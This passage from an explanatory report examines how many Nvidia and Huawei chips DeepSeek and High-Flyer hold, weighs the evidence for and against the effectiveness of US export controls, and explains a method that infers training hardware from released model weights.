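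DeepSeek kept mainly software from Fire-Flyer II. It trained DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeekMoE and V3 with HAI-LLM, an in-house framework that High-Flyer had introduced by 2023, but it gave up the PCIe cards and the shared network. *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, suggests that the A100 cluster's efficiencies likely carried over to the H800 clusters, which is mostly wrong for hardware.

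### The argument over export controls

R1's success in January 2025 led many people to conclude that US export controls had failed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure that May, arguing that they had cost US companies sales and encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake, but critics without that interest make a related argument.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that V3 shows export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the best. V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was no better on most tests. The difference comes almost entirely from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. A better design can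 therefore make up for a shortage of chips, at least for a time.

DeepSeek ran its early mixture-of-experts experiments on A100s or H800s, so the A100s may have helped it find that design. But a rival with more chips can copy a published design and use it to train a larger model, so chips still matter despite the saving.

Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek succeeded with chips the rules had not stopped it from buying. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, wrote that DeepSeek's chips appeared to be a mix of some shipped before they were banned, some not yet banned and some probably smuggled. He also considered V3's low cost roughly in line with the steady fall in the cost of training. *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise calls the lag in export controls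 "the key" to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster.

In January 2025, Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, explained that export controls take effect with a lag because a ban on new sales leaves existing data centres running. He said the real test would come when Chinese companies need to replace or expand those data centres. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies placed more emphasis on flaws in the rules, such as the link-speed test that exempted the H800 until October 2023.

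Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips rather than money, which suggests that the controls had some effect. Five months later, however, DeepSeek released V3. The controls may have restricted DeepSeek without stopping it from producing a competitive model.

The A100s are weak evidence about whether the controls failed. No rule covered them when High-Flyer bought at least the first half, so those purchases did not defeat or evade any control. They are also weak evidence that early purchases explain V3 and R1, because the main training of both models ran on H800s. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that it delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s obtained after the ban, a claim Nvidia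 disputed. The H800s are more direct evidence for Allen's criticism of the rules than the A100s are for any account of stockpiling.

DeepSeek might have managed without the A100s. Nvidia could still sell H800s to China for three months after High-Flyer founded the company. Without Fire-Flyer II, though, DeepSeek would have lacked software that its engineers had spent years developing and a cluster for small experiments. It would also have found hiring harder. Reuters has reported that DeepSeek attracted some of China's best researchers partly because few other Chinese companies ran an A100 supercomputer.

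The A100s do offer good evidence that export controls take effect with a lag. DeepSeek was still using these cards, a 2020 design, to prepare for R1 more than two years after the US restricted them. By then they were a poor choice for training a model like V3, so owning them was less of an advantage. That advantage shrank faster because High-Flyer had chosen a cheaper server design. A company with 10,000 A100s in Nvidia's standard servers could have kept training large models on them for longer.

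The lag also becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes. In April 2026, two and a half years after the ban on H800s, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Supporters of the controls can point to the H20s that Nvidia sold legally in the meantime and to alleged smuggling, but they would then be attributing DeepSeek's progress to continuing supply rather than old stock. Amodei repeated his case for strict controls in January 2026, calling chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a data centre with 160,000 Huawei chips. Critics can cite the plan as proof that the controls are creating a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, while supporters can cite it as a sign that DeepSeek cannot buy the Nvidia chips it would prefer.

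## How many GPUs High-Flyer and DeepSeek hold

Neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek has published a total for the GPUs it owns. They have described the 10,000 A100s in Fire-Flyer II and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek reported that it served V3 and R1 to all its users on at most 278 nodes of eight H800s, or 2,224 GPUs. It moved spare nodes to research and training at night, so those 2,224 may include some of the H800s that trained V3. Depending on the overlap, the companies' figures add up to about 12,000 to 14,000 chips. Outside estimates go as high as 60,000.

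### How the figure of 50,000 spread

The business site 36Kr reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 GPUs. Liang had discussed the same number with 36Kr's publication Waves, so the figure probably refers to Fire-Flyer II again rather than a separate count.

The larger figure comes from Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis. In November 2024 he posted on X that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and that people should stop acting as if it had only the A100 cluster. Hopper chips differ widely in speed, but people who repeated the number often ignored the differences. On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, the fastest of the versions in question. A day later MIT Technology Review quoted Patel's estimate of at least 50,000 in a passage about High-Flyer's stockpile of A100s, where readers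 would naturally take it for a count of A100s.

Wang gave no source. He may have had his own information, but *DeepSeek*, a German news report from heise online, suggests that he misunderstood a figure for all Hopper chips.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. heise online counts the remaining 30,000 as H20s and adds the 10,000 A100s, for a total of 60,000.

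Having "access" to GPUs does not necessarily mean owning them. Patel and colleagues say that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the GPUs, which are spread over more than one location and used for trading as well as AI, but that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. They refer readers to a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers for details, so the public cannot tell whether the count comes from shipping data, informants or inference.

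SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Some early accounts of the article quoted about $1.3 billion for the servers, so SemiAnalysis may have raised the figure soon after publication. The operating cost probably covers several years, because over a single year it would come to $1.80 per GPU-hour for 60,000 GPUs, almost as much as the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800.

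Price estimates from the research group Epoch AI allow a rough check on the server figure:

| Chips | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | $10,000–15,000 | $100–150 million |
| 10,000 H800s | $25,000–35,000 | $250–350 million |
| 10,000 H100s | $27,000–35,000 | $270–350 million |
| 30,000 H20s | $10,000–15,000 | $300–450 million |
| **All 60,000** | | **$920–1,300 million** |

Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete H100 server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs. Adding 38% to the price of every chip gives a total of $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion, which fits SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion. Without the H20s, the range would be about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, so SemiAnalysis must have included a large number of them. The agreement does not confirm the chip count, because SemiAnalysis probably also reached its figure by multiplying chips by prices.

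### What 50,000 Hopper chips amount to

An H100-equivalent is a count of mixed chips weighted by raw computing speed relative to one H100. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 and H800 both perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H20 manages 148 trillion, or 15% of that. On heise online's reading, the 50,000 Hopper chips come to

10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents.

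Each A100 has 32% of the raw speed of an H100, so the A100s add the equivalent of about 3,200 H100s. This brings the estimated fleet to a little over half the raw speed of the 50,000 H100s that Wang described.

Raw speed is a reasonable measure for training but undervalues the H20 for running models. To produce each token of a reply, a GPU has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and it does relatively few calculations with each one. Memory speed is then usually the limit. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100, and has 96 GB of memory instead of 80, which leaves more room for users' KV caches. Weighted by memory speed, the same 50,000 chips are worth

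10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 4 ÷ 3.35) ≈ 55,800 H100s.

The H20 does worse when a model processes a user's prompt, because the GPU handles many tokens at once and calculation speed again becomes the limit. Its value for a chatbot lies between the two weightings and depends on how long the prompts and replies are.

### Could High-Flyer have paid for them?

The commentator Glenn Luk checked the estimate against what a hedge fund of High-Flyer's size could earn. A generous version of that test assumes that the firm managed 100 billion yuan in every year from 2021 to 2024 and charged 1% a year. That would bring in 4 billion yuan. Servers worth $1.6 billion cost about 11.5 billion yuan, which leaves 7.5 billion to find. Funds of this kind commonly keep 20% of their clients' profits, so the clients would have had to make

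7.5 billion ÷ 0.20 = 37.5 billion yuan,

or 37.5% of the money under management over four years, before High-Flyer paid any salaries, electricity bills or taxes. This would have been difficult for a firm that apologised for its losses in December 2021 and had shrunk to just over 20 billion yuan by February 2025.

The test makes the $1.6 billion estimate look high for a company that, according to Patel and colleagues, had financed itself through High-Flyer. The estimate could still be right, because Liang and his partners may have earned a lot on their own money in the funds, and they could have borrowed. Patel and colleagues' more cautious claim, that the group had spent well over $500 million on hardware, is easier to reconcile with the fund's income.

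DeepSeek's account of how it served its models also casts doubt on the figure of 30,000 H20s. It said in March 2025 that it ran all its V3 and R1 services on H800s. A company with that many H20s would be expected to use them to serve models, the work they suit best, and to keep its H800s for training. The H20s may not have arrived by then. Nvidia could sell H20s freely until April 2025 and made over a million in the nine months before SemiAnalysis's article, so 30,000 would have been a small share of the supply.

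The H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate because sending them to China had always required a licence. If DeepSeek held 10,000 of them in China, someone almost certainly broke the export rules, although DeepSeek could legally have used H100s abroad.

### What US officials have alleged

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in April 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips whose export to China was restricted. That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate, but the committee did not make its own count. Nvidia responded that it follows the government's directions on what it can sell and where. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, alleged that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s.

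A single senior US official made the allegation about H100s that Reuters reported in June 2025, and gave no precise number either. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

Later allegations concern Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026)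 summarises a Reuters report from February 2026, in which a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells. Neither the official nor The Information published technical evidence.

### Identifying a chip from a model's weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that anyone with the model files can check. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the weights, or parameters, that DeepSeek and other companies release with their models.

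A developer fills a new model with random-looking numbers before training begins. Software generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the GPU divides the work among thousands of parallel threads. The thread count determines where each number goes. For example, the first of three threads fills positions 1, 4 and 7, while the first of four fills positions 1, 5 and 9. The same seed therefore produces different patterns on chips with different thread counts.

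In PyTorch, a large model's starting weights use 2,048 threads for each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, or processor cores. The totals are:

- **H100, H200 and H800:** 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- **Blackwell B200 and B300:** 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- **Blackwell GB200 and GB300:** 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

Training changes most of the weights but does not completely erase the pattern. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that some weights, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data, keep almost exactly their original values. The others remain weakly related to their starting values. DePue's team searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced these traces, then tested that combination on weights left out of the search.

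V3 matched the 132-core pattern, which fits the H800s that DeepSeek reported. Of the two V4 models released in April 2026, the smaller V4-Flash matched the 148-core pattern and the larger V4-Pro the 152-core one. The matches are too strong to be plausibly coincidental. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so the best match from chance alone would reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). For the six models that matched Blackwell, each model's strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

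The main alternative is an AMD chip, the MI300X, which an engineer can set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. It also needs a US licence for export to China. Nvidia and AMD chips round one calculation slightly differently, and V4-Flash contains 377 values where the difference would show. Owen reports that 363 of them matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely for that model because DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

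No detailed rebuttal seems to have appeared in the three weeks after publication. The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells to create V4-Flash's starting weights is strong, and it is only a little weaker for V4-Pro. The evidence that DeepSeek trained the models on Blackwells is less direct, because a developer can create the weights on one machine and train the model on another, although there is no obvious reason to do so for a run this large. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this gap in its summary but then says the models read as "Blackwell-trained". News coverage such as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also emphasises training.

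The method cannot settle the argument over the 10,000 H100s, because an H100 and an H800 leave the same pattern.

### How many Blackwells V4 needed

To estimate the size of each cluster, Unemployment Labs divided the operations needed for training by the chips' speed at 35% of their peak and by an assumed length of run:

| Model | Assumed length of run | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Six to eight weeks | 1,000–1,500 GPUs | 250–4,500 |
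| V4-Pro | Two to three months | 2,000–2,500 GPUs | 750–6,000 |

The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match supports the 35% assumption, which is almost exactly the rate V3 achieved on its H800s. It does little to confirm the figures for V4, because the chips were different and the length of the runs is a guess. A run twice as long would have needed half as many GPUs.

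If DeepSeek trained both models on the kinds of chip that created their weights, it had access to two sets of Blackwells, because the B200 and GB200 families are different hardware. The best estimates for the two sets would then total 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs. A GB200-class chip has about 2.5 times the raw speed of an H100, so the V4-Pro run alone would have used 5,000 to 6,300 H100-equivalents, a fifth to a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole Hopper fleet. Even with an exact figure for one run, the total would remain very uncertain, because a company also needs chips for experiments and for its users.

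DeepSeek might not own any of these Blackwells. The weights do not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. US rules have mainly controlled where a chip goes rather than who uses it, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwells in Malaysia over the internet without anyone shipping one to China. However, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that new US rules will curb Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad.

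### The move to Huawei chips

Counts of Nvidia chips are also becoming a poorer guide to DeepSeek's capacity. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that very little had been done with Huawei's Ascend chips despite the announced partnerships. By April 2026, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek was telling users that V4's capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR systems in volume later that year. DeepSeek now runs a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips in regular service and has published the code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

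DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Huawei has announced a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 950 series, about half that of an H100. At that speed, 160,000 chips would match about 80,000 H100s in raw speed, more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 50,000 Hopper chips. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and the finished chips may vary. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that Huawei sells the 950 in many versions because only a fraction of its chips and memory stacks meet the full specification.

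The sources for the September report said DeepSeek would use these chips to run models and had no current plans to train on them. This fits Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. Two months later, Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reported that DeepSeek intends to make the Ascend 950 the core training hardware for its next model. The plans may have changed, or the training may use Ascend chips other than those in the September report. Shan and Patel, who write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

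Adding the figures below would count some chips twice, because the estimates of what the companies own include some of the chips used in training runs.

| Status | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 10,000 A100s | Stated by High-Flyer's engineers |
| Owned or otherwise available | About 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | Estimate by Patel and colleagues; Nvidia disputes the H100s |
| Owned or on order in January 2025 | About 30,000 H20s | heise online's reading of the same estimate |
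| Allegedly smuggled | Thousands of chips | Report by The Information; Nvidia doubts it |
| Rented | No published figure; could include the Blackwells used for V4 | Possible under the rules, but unconfirmed |
| Planned | At least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited by TechNode |
| Used to train V3 | 2,048 H800s | Stated by DeepSeek |
| Used to train V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 Blackwells | Estimate by Unemployment Labs |
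| Used to train V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells | Estimate by Unemployment Labs |
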